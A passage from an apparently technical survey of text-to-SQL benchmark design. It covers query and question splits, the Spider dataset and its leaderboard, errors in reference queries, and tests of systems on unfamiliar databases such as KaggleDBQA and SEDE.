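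On ATIS, by contrast, about 80% of the outputs had a template that the model could not have copied, and 40% of those were correct. This explains how ATIS could be relatively easy under the query split. On Scholar, 70% of the outputs had such a template, but only about one in thirteen of those was correct. Some of the failures in the last column of the table are trivial, such as an extra comma, while others combine parts of known queries incorrectly.

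The model tended to repeat a known query when the correct query was short and to write a new one when it was long. On ATIS and GeoQuery, the queries it got right were also longer on average under the query split than under the question split. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suggest that longer queries may lead the model to recombine parts more often, which gives it a better chance of getting a new template right. Scholar shows the opposite pattern, but this is weak evidence because it rests on only 17 correct answers.

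These figures are imprecise for two reasons, though neither could account for a fall from 70% to 0%. First, the GeoQuery counts imply that 31% of the outputs were correct, but the paper's main results give 20% for the same model, and the paper does not explain the difference. Second, exact match rejected at least one correct query. For a question about which state bordering Pennsylvania has the largest population, the model's output found the maximum with a nested query, while the reference query sorted the states and kept the first.

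### Testing other explanations

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues tested whether the many paraphrases in the training data make a system memorise, and so do worse on new queries. They made versions of Advising, ATIS, GeoQuery and Restaurants with only one question per query. Accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell, and the gap between the splits narrowed only because the question split became harder. IMDB and Yelp, which already had little repetition, also had poor query-split scores.

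This control has a weakness: removing the paraphrases also removes most of the training data. The Advising dataset shrinks from 4,570 questions to about 211, and losing that many examples could have offset any benefit from less repetition.

Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, found some benefit from a milder version of the same idea. They used DROP, a dataset of questions about text passages, in which 20 of the 111 templates accounted for 90% of the examples. When they kept at most 20 training examples per template, their best system's accuracy on new templates rose from 0.8% to 13.2%. Heavy repetition can therefore worsen generalisation to new templates, though removing it does not solve the problem.

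Differences between the test sets are another possible explanation. Scholar's larger test set under the query split, for example, left about 16% fewer questions for training. Oren and colleagues repeated the comparison on four of the SQL datasets after deleting duplicate question-query pairs and making the two splits similar in size. They masked the values throughout and averaged over five training runs. The results for their basic network, which resembles the attention model of 2018, were as follows:

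| Dataset | Question split (%) | Query split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | 90.0 | 0.1 |
| ATIS | 70.5 | 12.3 |
| GeoQuery | 70.1 | 19.1 |
| Scholar | 69.1 | 11.6 |
| Average | 74.9 | 10.8 |

The fall was as large as in 2018, so duplicates and unequal sizes did not cause it. The main error was also the same, as 75.7% of the basic network's wrong answers on the development sets of the query splits followed a template from the training data.

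The best combination of remedies that Oren and colleagues tried used word representations from a pretrained language model, trained the network to link parts of the query to the right words of the question, and kept a record of the words the network had already used. This raised the average on the query split to 25.4%, against 72% on the question split. Another version, which built each query from the rules of SQL grammar, repeated known templates much less often, in 26.2% of its errors. Its accuracy was only 14.1%, so, as with Scholar in 2018, copying fewer templates did not lead to many more correct queries.

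The Advising result is less certain than its 414 test questions suggest. They come from just 17 templates, and a system that fails on a template is likely to fail on most of its paraphrases, so a different random choice of templates might have given a noticeably different score. The Restaurants result is even less certain, because each round of the 2018 test had about two templates.

Difficulty with names and other values might also explain the gap between the splits. To test this, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues reran most of the systems with the values already identified and replaced by placeholders. On Advising's question split, the attention model's accuracy rose from 29% to 88%, so much of its difficulty there had been in finding the right values. On the query split, its accuracy stayed at 0%. Query-split results did improve on other datasets, for instance from 2% to 32% on Restaurants,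 but the gap between the splits remained.

### Why accuracy on Academic barely fell

Academic is the main exception in the 2018 results, where its score fell only from 81% to 74%. This is partly because nearly every question has its own template, which makes the two splits almost the same test.

The copying model's 74% on new templates is more surprising, since it scored only 9% on IMDB and 4% on Yelp, where templates also rarely repeat. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions explains the higher score. After the fixed opening "return me", each question names what to return and may then add conditions. One question is about an author's papers, and another is about an author's papers in a particular journal. The added phrase corresponds to an added condition in the query.

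This makes Academic useful evidence that neural networks of 2018 could combine known parts when the questions followed a regular form. A dataset's query-split score depends on the system, on how regular the dataset's language is, and on whether the training templates contain the parts that the test queries need. Restaurants has only about 20 templates to learn from, so a system may never have seen some of the conditions or columns that a test query requires. The low score on Restaurants is therefore weaker evidence that systems can't recombine parts than a low score on ATIS would be, because ATIS has 947 templates.

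### Little effect with logical forms

ATIS and GeoQuery also exist in versions that replace SQL with logical forms, which express the meaning of a question in a notation based on formal logic. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained two existing systems on these versions and found that the choice of split had only a limited effect. This seems to challenge their argument, since the questions are the same as in the SQL versions.

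They attribute this to logical forms matching the wording of questions more closely than SQL does. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms. In ATIS, the logical form of a request for flights from one airport to another has an extra element if the traveller uses the word "flights", but not if the traveller asks for "a reservation". SQL removes such differences, so the logical-form datasets have more distinct templates, and their parts correspond more directly to parts of the sentence. The researchers think this encourages a system to learn how the parts combine.

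The split itself may also be weaker, because paraphrases with different logical forms count as separate templates, so one can go into training and the other into the test. A test question can then have a new template and still ask for something the system has already learned to answer. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues did not measure how much each explanation contributes.

Held-out templates in logical form can still be difficult for much larger systems. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two small open language models on a version of GeoQuery with a different logical notation. On new templates, Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 50.4%. Further training that rewarded the models for their complete output raised the scores to 77.9% and 52.5%. The fine-tuned models' errors often reproduced structures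 from the training data, much as the copying model's had in 2018.

### When a question split is a fair test

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues argue that the question split is still useful, depending on the purpose of the test. Suppose a system will answer questions in one domain, and its makers are confident that their dataset covers every query users might need. The remaining difficulty is that people phrase the same request in different ways, and a question split measures how well the system handles this.

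*EHRSQL* (2023), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, uses this design on purpose. It includes every question template in the training, validation and test sets, and separates only the paraphrases. It also has more test questions for the templates that a physician rated as important. The score is useful to a hospital whose staff ask questions that fit these templates, but it doesn't measure how well a model handles other requests.

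In *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025) studied questions that executives at a large bank had sent to its database administrators. About 30% of the queries had a template that occurred only once. The researchers estimate that if the questions had arrived one after another, more than half would have had the same template as an earlier one. Using the question split requires confidence that the dataset covers what users will ask, which would have been misplaced at this bank. But a test made up entirely of new templates would also have misrepresented the questions its administrators received.

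This result comes from one organisation, so it is uncertain how far it applies elsewhere. The share of familiar templates would probably also grow with the stock of past queries, but *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (Li, Mimno and Jo, 2026) suggests that full coverage would still be hard to reach. In a collection of 20,489 queries for 376 databases, the 605 most common SQL patterns covered 70% of the queries, but covering 90% took 2,565 patterns. There would be even more query templates than patterns. However, the queries came from benchmarks or from a language model, so their frequencies may not match those in real use.

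The 2018 baseline's method can help when questions recur. Jivani and colleagues built a system that stores templates of checked queries. If the system decides that a new question fits a template, a language model fills in only the values. Otherwise, the model writes the whole query. On recurring questions that the researchers created for the BIRD databases, the system was almost 90% accurate, compared with about 60% when the model only saw similar examples in its prompt.

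One failure under the simpler method shows why rewording remains a serious test. The model had an example that paired a question about school meals in Contra Costa County with the correct query. For nearly the same question about Los Angeles, it used the enrolment column instead of the example's column for free or reduced-price meals.

### Reporting both splits

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend evaluating new systems on both splits. A user can then weigh the two scores by how often requests are likely to recur. The researchers also recommend including results with the real values in place, because replacing them with placeholders makes the task noticeably easier.

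Some later papers followed the advice, including *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023), which reports results on both splits of GeoQuery. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) applies the principle outside SQL, dividing its test questions about geographical data by template to prevent leakage. Others define a template more strictly, such as *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025), which masks table and column names as well as values.

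The project's public repository, jkkummerfeld's *text2sql-data*, lists four versions of the datasets, and the 2018 paper used only the first. The later versions correct errors, so the same system may score differently on them, and comparisons with the 2018 scores need some care.

A query split is also informative only about a system that has learned from the training part. In *Battle of the Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the query-split test sets to test models that saw at most five example queries in the prompt. The best results for GPT-3.5, the strongest model in the comparison, were 42.3% on GeoQuery, 6.3% on Scholar, 2.9% on ATIS and 0.3% on Advising. Sun and colleagues say that the split made some of their scores lower than those in earlier work. But because they did not train the models on these datasets, the split could affect the results only through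 the choice of test questions and examples. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-3.5 could recombine queries it had learned, and may be due more to unfamiliar databases and their unstated conventions.

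## Spider and the held-out database, 2018 onwards

Spider combines the varied queries of the single-domain datasets with WikiSQL's rule that test tables do not occur in training. Yu and colleagues at Yale University released it in 2018 with 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries on 200 databases from 138 domains. A database has about five tables on average, so many questions require joins. The best system in their experiments answered 12.4% of the questions on unseen databases correctly, measured by exact match. By late 2023 the highest execution accuracy on the test set was 91.2%. Scores this high are good evidence that systems can handle new schemas, but weaker evidence that they can handle new query structures, because most of the SQL patterns in the evaluation data also occur in training.

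### How students built the dataset

Few organisations publish their databases, so Yu and colleagues gathered them from several places. About 70 came from university courses, SQL tutorials, textbooks and files found online. Another 40 came from DatabaseAnswers, a website with over 1,000 database designs. These designs had no rows, so the researchers filled them with a data-generating tool and corrected important fields by hand to make the contents look natural.

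The researchers built the remaining 90 databases from about 500 tables in WikiSQL's development and test sets. They grouped related tables and added foreign keys, sometimes creating an extra table to link two others. Nearly half of Spider's databases therefore consist of Wikipedia tables that were not designed to work together.

Eight computer science students then wrote 20 to 50 questions for each database, each with a SQL query. Unlike the makers of WikiSQL, they used no templates or scripts. The queries for each database had to cover a list of SQL components, including joins, grouping, sorting, conditions on groups, nested queries, and the operations `INTERSECT`, `EXCEPT` and `UNION`, which combine the results of two queries. Each table had to appear in at least one query.

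This list changed the mix of queries considerably. Yu and colleagues counted 1,491 uses of `GROUP BY` in Spider, compared with 227 in the eight single-domain datasets together, and 1,335 uses of `ORDER BY`, compared with 161. The difference is smaller for nested queries, with 844 in Spider and 523 in the older datasets, most of them in ATIS and GeoQuery.

A second student checked each query, and native English speakers corrected the questions and added another wording to some of them. The most experienced annotator made the final decisions. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours on the work. Spider has 1.8 questions per query, so it repeats queries far less than Advising does.

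The method probably also made the queries for different databases similar in structure. Students worked from the same list of SQL components each time, and when several queries would answer a question, they followed a common rule about which form to use. The rule prevented similar questions from getting very different SQL, which would have made training harder. But the shared list and rule also make it likely that the training queries contain most of the structures needed for the test databases.

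### Simplifications

Yu and colleagues left out several difficulties to keep the task feasible. Real databases often have abbreviated column names, such as `stu_id`, which the researchers rewrote as ordinary words, such as "student id". They also excluded questions that require outside knowledge. For example, they excluded "Display the employee id for the employees who report to John", because a system would have to know that the person an employee reports to is their manager. They also excluded questions about how long someone lived if the table had only the years of birth and death.

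Questions also had to be specific. Instead of asking for the most popular class at a university, student annotators asked for the name of the class that the largest number of students were taking. This wording makes clear what "popular" means and which column to return, which a system cannot learn from examples when the database is new.

In the first version of the task, systems received a list of the correct values for each question, and exact match ignored values when scoring. Yu and colleagues argued that structure and columns mattered more while accuracy was so low, and that real users could look up the values they wanted.

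Most of these restrictions make the test fairer, since a system cannot be expected to guess the conventions of a database it has never seen. They also make a Spider score weak evidence of how well a system handles databases with cryptic column names or unstated conventions, where it needs documentation or examples as well as the schema.

### Example split and database split

Yu and colleagues added 1,659 questions from Restaurants, GeoQuery, Scholar, Academic, IMDB and Yelp that met their rules, which brought the total to 11,840 questions on 206 databases. They then divided the data in two ways to measure the effect of new databases. The example split, their name for a question split, divides the questions at random into 8,659 for training, 1,034 for development and 2,147 for testing. The database split has the same number of questions in each part but keeps all the questions on a database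 together, with 146 databases for training, 20 for development and 40 for testing. Its training set includes all six older databases, so GeoQuery, for example, can't test a system trained on the full set on an unseen database.

The table gives exact match on the test set for the five systems, which Yu and colleagues adapted to take account of the schema.

| System | Example split (%) | Database split (%) |
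|---|---|---|
| Basic word-by-word network | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| The same with attention | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| The same with copying | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| SQLNet | 18.3 | 12.4 |
| TypeSQL | 33.0 | 8.2 |

TypeSQL was well ahead of SQLNet on familiar databases but behind it on new ones. Both fill in a fixed form, but TypeSQL also labels words in the question using the column names and the contents of the database. These labels evidently helped much more when the system had trained on the same columns. As with the query split on GeoQuery, a developer who looked only at the random split would have chosen the system that did worse on new databases.

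Yu and colleagues scored the parts of each query separately, using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous elements. TypeSQL's score fell from 77.3 to 36.4 for the columns and functions in the `SELECT` clause, but only from 78.4 to 66.2 for the SQL keywords, which reflect the structure of the query. SQLNet's keyword score fell similarly, from 76.1 to 64.0. New databases mainly made it harder to find the right columns, while much of what the systems had learned about structure still applied. Accuracy also declined as the number of foreign keys in a database rose, since there were more tables to choose from and more joins to work out.

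The comparison does not isolate the effect of a new database. The example split can put one wording of a query in training and another in the test set, so a test question's query, as well as its database, may have appeared in training. The two test sets also contain different questions, and the example split's test set includes some from the older datasets. Wang, Lapata and Titov (2020), in *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, found a gap of similar size with a stronger system, which scored 78.2% when training and test questions shared databases and 56.4% when they did not. However, their random split has the same weakness.

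Yu and colleagues give the best database-split score as 9.7%, not 12.4%, in the abstract of their conference paper. They updated the scoring program and all their baseline results in October 2018, which may explain the difference.

### Scores from 2018 to 2023

Accuracy rose quickly once researchers designed systems for unseen schemas and added pretrained language models. On Yale's *Spider 1.0* leaderboard, the system IRNet reached 46.7% exact match on the hidden test set in May 2019, and 54.7% with the language model BERT. A year later, RAT-SQL with BERT reached 65.6%.

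The scoring also changed. According to the project's change log, in January 2020 Yu and colleagues required systems competing on execution accuracy to supply the values in their queries themselves, by copying them from the question, finding them in the database or generating numbers. In June 2020 the group corrected errors in the development and test sets, changing about 4% of the development examples. In November 2020 it adopted the test suites of Zhong, Yu and Klein as the official measure. The earliest execution scores may therefore not be exactly comparable with later ones.

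These are some of the leaderboard's entries, with both measures on the test set:

| Date | System | Execution accuracy (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GAZP + BERT | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| November 2020 | BRIDGE v2 + BERT (ensemble) | 68.3 | 67.5 |
| July 2021 | T5-3B + PICARD | 75.1 | 71.9 |
| February 2023 | RESDSQL-3B + NatSQL | 79.9 | 72.0 |
| April 2023 | DIN-SQL + GPT-4 | 85.3 | 60.0 |
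| August 2023 | DAIL-SQL + GPT-4 | 86.6 | – |
| November 2023 | MiniSeek | 91.2 | 81.5 |

Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, date the 85.3% for DIN-SQL, their own system, to March 2023. Its exact match was 60.0%, lower than RAT-SQL's three years earlier. T5-3B + PICARD had learned from Spider's training set how the students wrote their queries. DIN-SQL instead prompted GPT-4 with instructions and a few examples, so it probably often wrote correct queries in a different form from the students'. From this point, exact match was a poor guide to which system was better.

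### The leaderboard and scores in 2026

The Spider leaderboard no longer appears to be maintained. In March 2025 its latest entry was MiniSeek, an anonymous submission dated 2 November 2023 and marked "Code and paper coming soon". Its news section directed readers to Spider 2.0, a harder successor with more realistic databases. XLANG Lab, the group behind Spider 2.0, says that the original Spider and two related conversational benchmarks attracted over 300 submissions. Scores on Spider 2.0 have risen fast, and *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) lists a top score of 96.70% on one of the benchmark's tracks in May 2026.

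Researchers still use the original Spider, but they now run the test set themselves, so it is no longer hidden. *Semantic Parsing on spider*, a community-run list of results, gives 89.65% for XiYan-SQL in November 2024. In August 2026, Xu, Wang and colleagues reported in *SDAM* that an open model of 30 billion parameters scored 88.0%, slightly above the 87.9% they list for an earlier system that used GPT-4o. None of these scores exceeds MiniSeek's, but the record is hard to determine without an official ranking.

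The same language model can also produce very different scores. In *Agentic-SQL Revisited*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran six configurations on all 2,147 test questions. DeepSeek V3, with three examples in its prompt, scored 51.5%, whereas Xu and colleagues list 79.6% for GBV-SQL, a more elaborate system based on that model. Su and colleagues' best configuration scored 82.2% with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before the query. It answered 79.3% of the hardest questions correctly. In 2018, SQLNet scored 1.3% on this group by exact match.

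Xu and colleagues' system answers the test questions in sequence and saves lessons from its own attempts, linking each lesson to particular tables and columns. It receives no correct answers, but by the later questions on a database it has already worked with the schema, so the database is no longer fully unseen. This memory raised accuracy on Spider only slightly, from 87.62% to 88.01% with their main model, a difference of about eight questions.

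### Faults in the reference queries

Differences of this size mean little if some of the reference queries are wrong or arbitrary. Pourreza and Rafiei found that 234 of the 1,034 development queries (23%) could have ties. If a question asks for the student with the highest grade and two students share that grade, one correct query may return both and another only one. Other queries return a column that can have several values for each group, and the database system returns just one of them.

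To estimate the effect, the researchers rewrote 206 reference queries, mostly so that they returned all tied rows. When they scored the revised set against the original, execution accuracy was 92.3%, which they describe as a loose upper limit on what a system could achieve. A system can exceed it by following the students' habit of returning only one row.

They then examined 102 development questions on which both DIN-SQL and a fine-tuned T5 model had failed by execution accuracy. Two annotators judged the queries without knowing which were the references. They accepted 81.6% of DIN-SQL's queries, 67.3% of the reference queries and 25.5% of the T5 model's. The rule that questions must be specific had not removed every ambiguity. One question asked for the names of car makers, and the database had one column with "Ford" and another with "Ford Motor Company". The reference used the first and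 DIN-SQL the second, and the annotators accepted both.

Independent judges would have been better, because both annotators co-authored DIN-SQL, but the blind labelling reduces the risk of bias. The sample also exaggerates how often the references are wrong, because it contains only questions on which two systems disagreed with the references. If about a third of these references are faulty, they make up roughly 3% of the development set. The annotators accepted DIN-SQL's queries for more questions, nearly 8% of the set, because a query can be correct without matching a correct reference.

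The T5 model made nearly the same pattern of errors as the reference queries on ties, grouping and some nested queries. It had trained on queries by the same group of students. Under a database split, the same people can write both the training and test queries, so a fine-tuned system can benefit from having learned their habits even when the schema is new.

More recent results on the development set are close to this range. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right* (2026) reports that a system correctly answered 92.6% of 983 questions, after excluding 51 where the answer was unclear or the question was ambiguous. Because of this exclusion, the figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's scores or the 92.3% limit, but it suggests that few clear questions in Spider's development set are still difficult for a good system.

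### Familiar patterns in new databases

Splitting by database ensures that the evaluation databases are new, but their questions can still require SQL patterns seen in training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation with Hierarchical SQL-to-Question Generation*, report that only 20% of the patterns in Spider's evaluation data are absent from the training data. They evaluated on the development set because the test set was still hidden.

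Probably fewer than 20% of questions have a new pattern, since a pattern that occurs in both parts is likely to be common. Wu and colleagues divide queries into clauses and say that even an unseen pattern always consists of clause patterns that are common in training.

Spider's training set also has far fewer complex structures than queries. *SyntaxSQLNet* (2018), which presents an early system for the benchmark, counts about 280 complex patterns among more than 4,000 training queries. It fills the 50 most frequent patterns with names and values from WikiSQL tables to create about 98,000 extra question-query pairs. On the leaderboard, adding these pairs to the training data raised the system's exact match on the test set from 19.7% to 27.2%. Training on the same patterns with other tables therefore helped on new databases, although the extra pairs also trained the system to match words to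 columns.

In *Conversational Text-to-SQL*, Parthasarathi, Zeng and Hakkani-Tür (2023) measured how much performance depends on familiar query structures. They represented each query as a parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and left out names and values, so each tree corresponds roughly to a SQL pattern. First, they scored only the development questions whose trees occurred in the combined training data of Spider and two conversational datasets based on the same databases. Then, to test unfamiliar structures on familiar databases, they pooled the training and development data, split them again so that both parts shared databases, retrained the system and scored the questions with unseen trees. The table shows their results for T5-Large with PICARD, a method that stops the model from writing invalid SQL.

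| Spider questions | Exact match (%) | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All development questions, new databases | 75.1 | 79.4 |
| Known parse tree, new database | 81.2 | 85.0 |
| New parse tree, known database | 49.4 | 61.1 |

The first two rows also allow an estimate for questions that combine a new tree with a new database, which the paper does not score separately. Let *u* be the share of development questions with a new tree, and *x* the exact match on them. The overall score is a weighted average:

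75.1 = 81.2(1 − *u*) + *xu*, so *x* = 81.2 − 6.1/*u*.

If *u* is 20%, *x* is about 51%. If *u* is 10%, *x* is only about 20%. Since *x* cannot be negative, at least 7.5% of the questions must have a new tree. The system scored 75.1% overall, but it got at most about half of the questions with new trees right, unless new trees are more common than Wu and colleagues' count suggests.

This system appears to have had more trouble with a new structure than with a new database. Part of the difference may be due to length, because rare structures are often longer and would be harder even if the system had seen them. The third row also comes from a retrained system and different questions.

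One of the system's errors shows what a new structure can involve. The question was "How many customers have loans that total more than 5000?" The correct query groups the loans by customer, keeps the customers whose total is above 5,000, and counts them in an outer query. The system used the right tables, grouping and condition but put the count inside the grouped query, which returns the number of loans for each such customer instead of the number of customers.

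Spider's test queries usually apply structures seen in training to table and column names that are new to the model. Su and colleagues' description of Spider as "the canonical compositional-generalization benchmark" therefore does not fit well.

The held-out databases may also be less new than they seem. Yu and colleagues split Spider into three parts by database, not by domain, and its 200 databases cover only 138 domains. Most domains have one database, but some, such as flight information, have several, so related databases can be on both sides of the split.

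Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Structural Generalization in Text-to-SQL*, tested whether a system needs the schema to work out the structure of a query. They trained a model to predict which SQL keywords, functions and nested parts the correct query contains, and counted a prediction as right only if it had all of them. The model was right for 86.1% of the development set when given only the question, and for 87.3% when also given the schema.

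A competent person would also take a phrase such as "for each" as a clue that a query needs grouping, so this need not be memorisation. But the right structure can also depend on how a database stores its information. One database may have a table of singers, while another has a table of people in which "singer" is a value in an occupation column, so a question about singers needs an extra condition in the second. If such cases were common in Spider, the question alone would predict the structure less often. When Li and colleagues altered Spider's schemas so that the same questions needed different queries, the accuracy of all four systems they tested fell sharply.

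## Testing models on databases from other sources, 2020 to 2026

In Spider, the same group of students wrote the questions and queries for both training and testing. A stricter test uses databases, questions and queries that other people made for other purposes. Suhr, Chang and colleagues (*Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, 2020) ran such a test on the eight single-domain datasets that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues used in 2018. Their system had an execution accuracy of 69.0% on Spider's development set, but 41.6% on GeoQuery and less than 1% on ATIS and Scholar. Some of the failures involved conventions that the system could not have inferred, so the drop does not measure generalisation alone.

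### One system, eight unfamiliar datasets

Suhr and colleagues trained their system on Spider and WikiSQL but excluded all examples from the eight older datasets, even those in Spider's official training set. They could therefore use most of the older datasets' training questions as test questions.

The system was good for its time, with a best run of 65.8% exact match on Spider's development set when the top system on the leaderboard had 70.6%. Its input included the question and the schema but not the rows, so it had to use the column names to infer which column a name in the question belonged to. It also had to supply the values in its queries, which many Spider systems of the time replaced with placeholders.

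Adding WikiSQL to the training data raised accuracy on GeoQuery from 35.6% to 41.6%, but on Spider only from 68.4% to 69.0%, so testing on Spider alone would have shown little of the benefit. Suhr and colleagues suggest that WikiSQL helped because it covers many domains and more often requires the system to work out which column a name belongs to.

### Filtering out empty results

Empty results make execution accuracy particularly misleading on Restaurants, where 51.6% of the reference queries return nothing. A program that answered every question with an empty table would score 51.6%, higher than the system's 45.2%.

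The researchers dealt with this by reporting a second score on a filtered set of questions. They removed every question whose correct result was an empty table or a count of zero, and every question whose query needs a value that the question does not contain. In Restaurants, for example, a "good" restaurant is one with a rating above 2.5. They also removed queries that return more than one column, because the choice of columns often follows a convention of the dataset. In Advising, queries for a list of classes always return the department, name, number and semester.

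The filter left 27 of the 378 Restaurants questions, and the system answered about one of them correctly (3.7%). The table gives the results for all eight datasets. The empty-table program scores 0% on every filtered set.

| Dataset | All questions | Filtered questions | Empty-table program, all (%) | System, all (%) | System, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 598 | 532 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
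| IMDB | 131 | 107 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 24.6 |
| Yelp | 128 | 54 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Academic | 196 | 180 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| Restaurants | 378 | 27 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 3.7 |
| Advising | 2,858 | 309 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 2.3 |
| ATIS | 486 | 289 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 0.8 |
| Scholar | 599 | 394 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Without the filter, Yelp would have looked easier than GeoQuery. The filtered scores for Yelp and Restaurants are imprecise because so few questions remain.

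### Columns that the question does not name

Spider's questions often name the column to use. One question asks about professionals "who live in the state of Hawaii or the state of Wisconsin", and the database has a column called `state`. Suhr and colleagues used text matching to check whether each question names every column that its query compares with a value. This was true of 72.4% of Spider's development questions, 32.4% of GeoQuery's and at most 8.2% in each of the other seven datasets.

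For the same Spider questions, Lee, Polozov and Richardson (2021), in *KaggleDBQA*, give a figure of only 39.2%. The likely reason is that many queries do not compare a column with a value at all. According to Suhr and colleagues, about 55% of Spider's questions need no value copied into the query. If they counted all of these as naming every necessary column, and if a share *x* of the remaining 45% really do so, then

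0.55 + 0.45*x* = 0.724, so *x* ≈ 0.39.

This is close to the lower figure. Lee and colleagues put GeoQuery's rate at 3.8% and none of the older datasets above 5.2%. Spider's questions are unusually explicit by either count, but the 72.4% figure probably overstates how often their wording helps a system place a value.

When a question's wording doesn't show what a name refers to, the system needs other information to interpret it. For the IMDB question "List 'James Bond' directors", it searched for a director called James Bond instead of a film with that title. The researchers examined 20 wrong answers from each of the eight datasets and found that 40.0% searched for a name in the wrong column. Another 28.8% had errors in where a name began or ended, although an answer could contain more than one kind of error. The system treated "FIN 340" as the name of a course, for example, but the Advising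 database stores the department and the number in separate columns.

### Domain phrases and larger schemas

Some phrases need different queries depending on what they describe. In GeoQuery, the smallest city is the one with the lowest population, but the smallest state is the one with the smallest area, even though the table of states also has a population column. The system ordered the states by population. It also answered "how many people live in austin" by counting rows, because "how many" usually calls for a count, although the database stores the number of inhabitants in a column. Yu and colleagues had excluded such questions from Spider, so its scores provide little evidence of this ability.

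Some of the older databases are also much larger than Spider's. ATIS, for example, has 32 tables. A query for flights from Phoenix to Milwaukee has to use the `city` table and the table that links cities to airports twice each, once for the origin and once for the destination.

The system's design made such queries harder. It wrote each query in a shortened notation without joins, and a program then added the joins by following the foreign keys. The notation can express 97.4% of Spider's queries but only 17.3% of those in ATIS, because it can't use one table in two roles, so the system couldn't write correct queries for most ATIS questions, whatever it had learned about language. However, a version that wrote full SQL also scored 0.8% on ATIS, so the notation was not the only obstacle.

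### Conventions that a system cannot guess

For the Scholar question "papers from 2014", the system returned the papers' titles. The reference query returns their identification numbers, so the answer counted as wrong. Nothing in the question or schema indicates which column to return.

Gan, Chen and Purver (2021), in *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, argue that part of the drop in accuracy is unsurprising. They asked five computer science graduate students to write a query for the GeoQuery question "how many major cities are there?" None got it right, because GeoQuery counts a city as major if it has more than 150,000 inhabitants, a definition missing from the question. A system that fails on this question lacks that definition, so its failure is not evidence that it generalises badly.

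Suhr and colleagues had already dealt with part of this problem. Their filter excludes the question about major cities because its text does not contain the number 150,000. The filter keeps the Scholar question, but they counted such cases separately and found an ambiguous choice of column in 26.9% of the wrong answers they examined. They also suggested that future tests could give a system a few examples from each new database so that it could learn the database's conventions.

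The average of 26.9% conceals large differences. An ambiguous column occurred in 16 of the 20 wrong answers from ATIS, 11 from Yelp, 9 from Scholar, 4 from Advising and 3 from Academic, but in none from GeoQuery, IMDB or Restaurants. Suppose that choosing the right column would have corrected every one of these answers. Accuracy on Scholar would then rise from 0.5% to

0.5 + 99.5 × 9/20 ≈ 45%.

By the same calculation, Yelp would rise to about 64%, and Academic and Advising to about 22% each. GeoQuery and IMDB would stay the same. ATIS would too, because all 20 of its wrong answers also searched the wrong column for a name.

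This is a generous allowance, since many of the answers had other faults too, yet every dataset would still score below Spider's 69.0%. Conventions about which column to return could explain much of the low score on Scholar and Yelp, but little of it on the other datasets. These estimates are rough because they use only 20 answers per dataset. Some errors classed as other types may also come from conventions about conditions, so 26.9% may understate the total effect of conventions.

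### KaggleDBQA and a few examples per database

Lee and colleagues built the KaggleDBQA benchmark partly to test systems the way Suhr and colleagues had proposed. They took eight databases from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and kept the original column names, such as `t_fed_rev` for total federal revenue. Twenty people wrote 400 questions after reading descriptions of the columns instead of the column names. The researchers wrote the SQL and excluded about a third of the questions, including those with yes-or-no answers, which left 272. *From Questions to Queries* (2025) tests a newer system on all 272 and lists tables with up to 2.3 million rows.

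With the same training, RAT-SQL scored 65.6% exact match on Spider's test set but 13.6% on KaggleDBQA. Large schemas are not the main source of the difficulty, since three of KaggleDBQA's eight databases have only one table.

The researchers then measured how much extra information helped. For each database, they used 30% of the questions (6 to 16) for further training and tested on the rest. An administrator could write this many examples in one or two hours. The table shows the effect of these examples and of three other changes.

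| RAT-SQL's training and input | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on Spider only | 13.6 |
| With a few examples from the test database | 18.0 |
| The same, with readable column names | 23.1 |
| The same examples, original names, and training on the other seven databases | 22.8 |
| The same, with descriptions of the columns | 26.8 |

Readable names helped more than the examples did, so part of the original drop came from obscure abbreviations. But even with readable names, the system got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. One was about nuclear plants "in preparation" in Japan, which the database records as "Under Construction".

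A few examples added only 4.4 percentage points. This could mean that unstated conventions were not the main difficulty, or that RAT-SQL needed more than a dozen examples to learn them, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### SEDE and questions from real users

*Text-to-SQL in the Wild* (2021) introduced SEDE, a benchmark of 12,023 queries that users of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange wrote to explore its data. Each query is paired with the title its writer gave it. SEDE tests how well a system handles requests that people made for their own purposes, but not whether it can handle a new schema, because all the queries use one database of 29 tables.

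The researchers sampled 100 of these requests and found 87 in which the query contained something that the title did not specify clearly, compared with 14 for Spider and 15 for ATIS. For example, the query for a list of users with many downvotes excludes a special account that isn't a person. The queries also vary far more in structure than Spider's, with 10,664 SQL patterns compared with 1,059.

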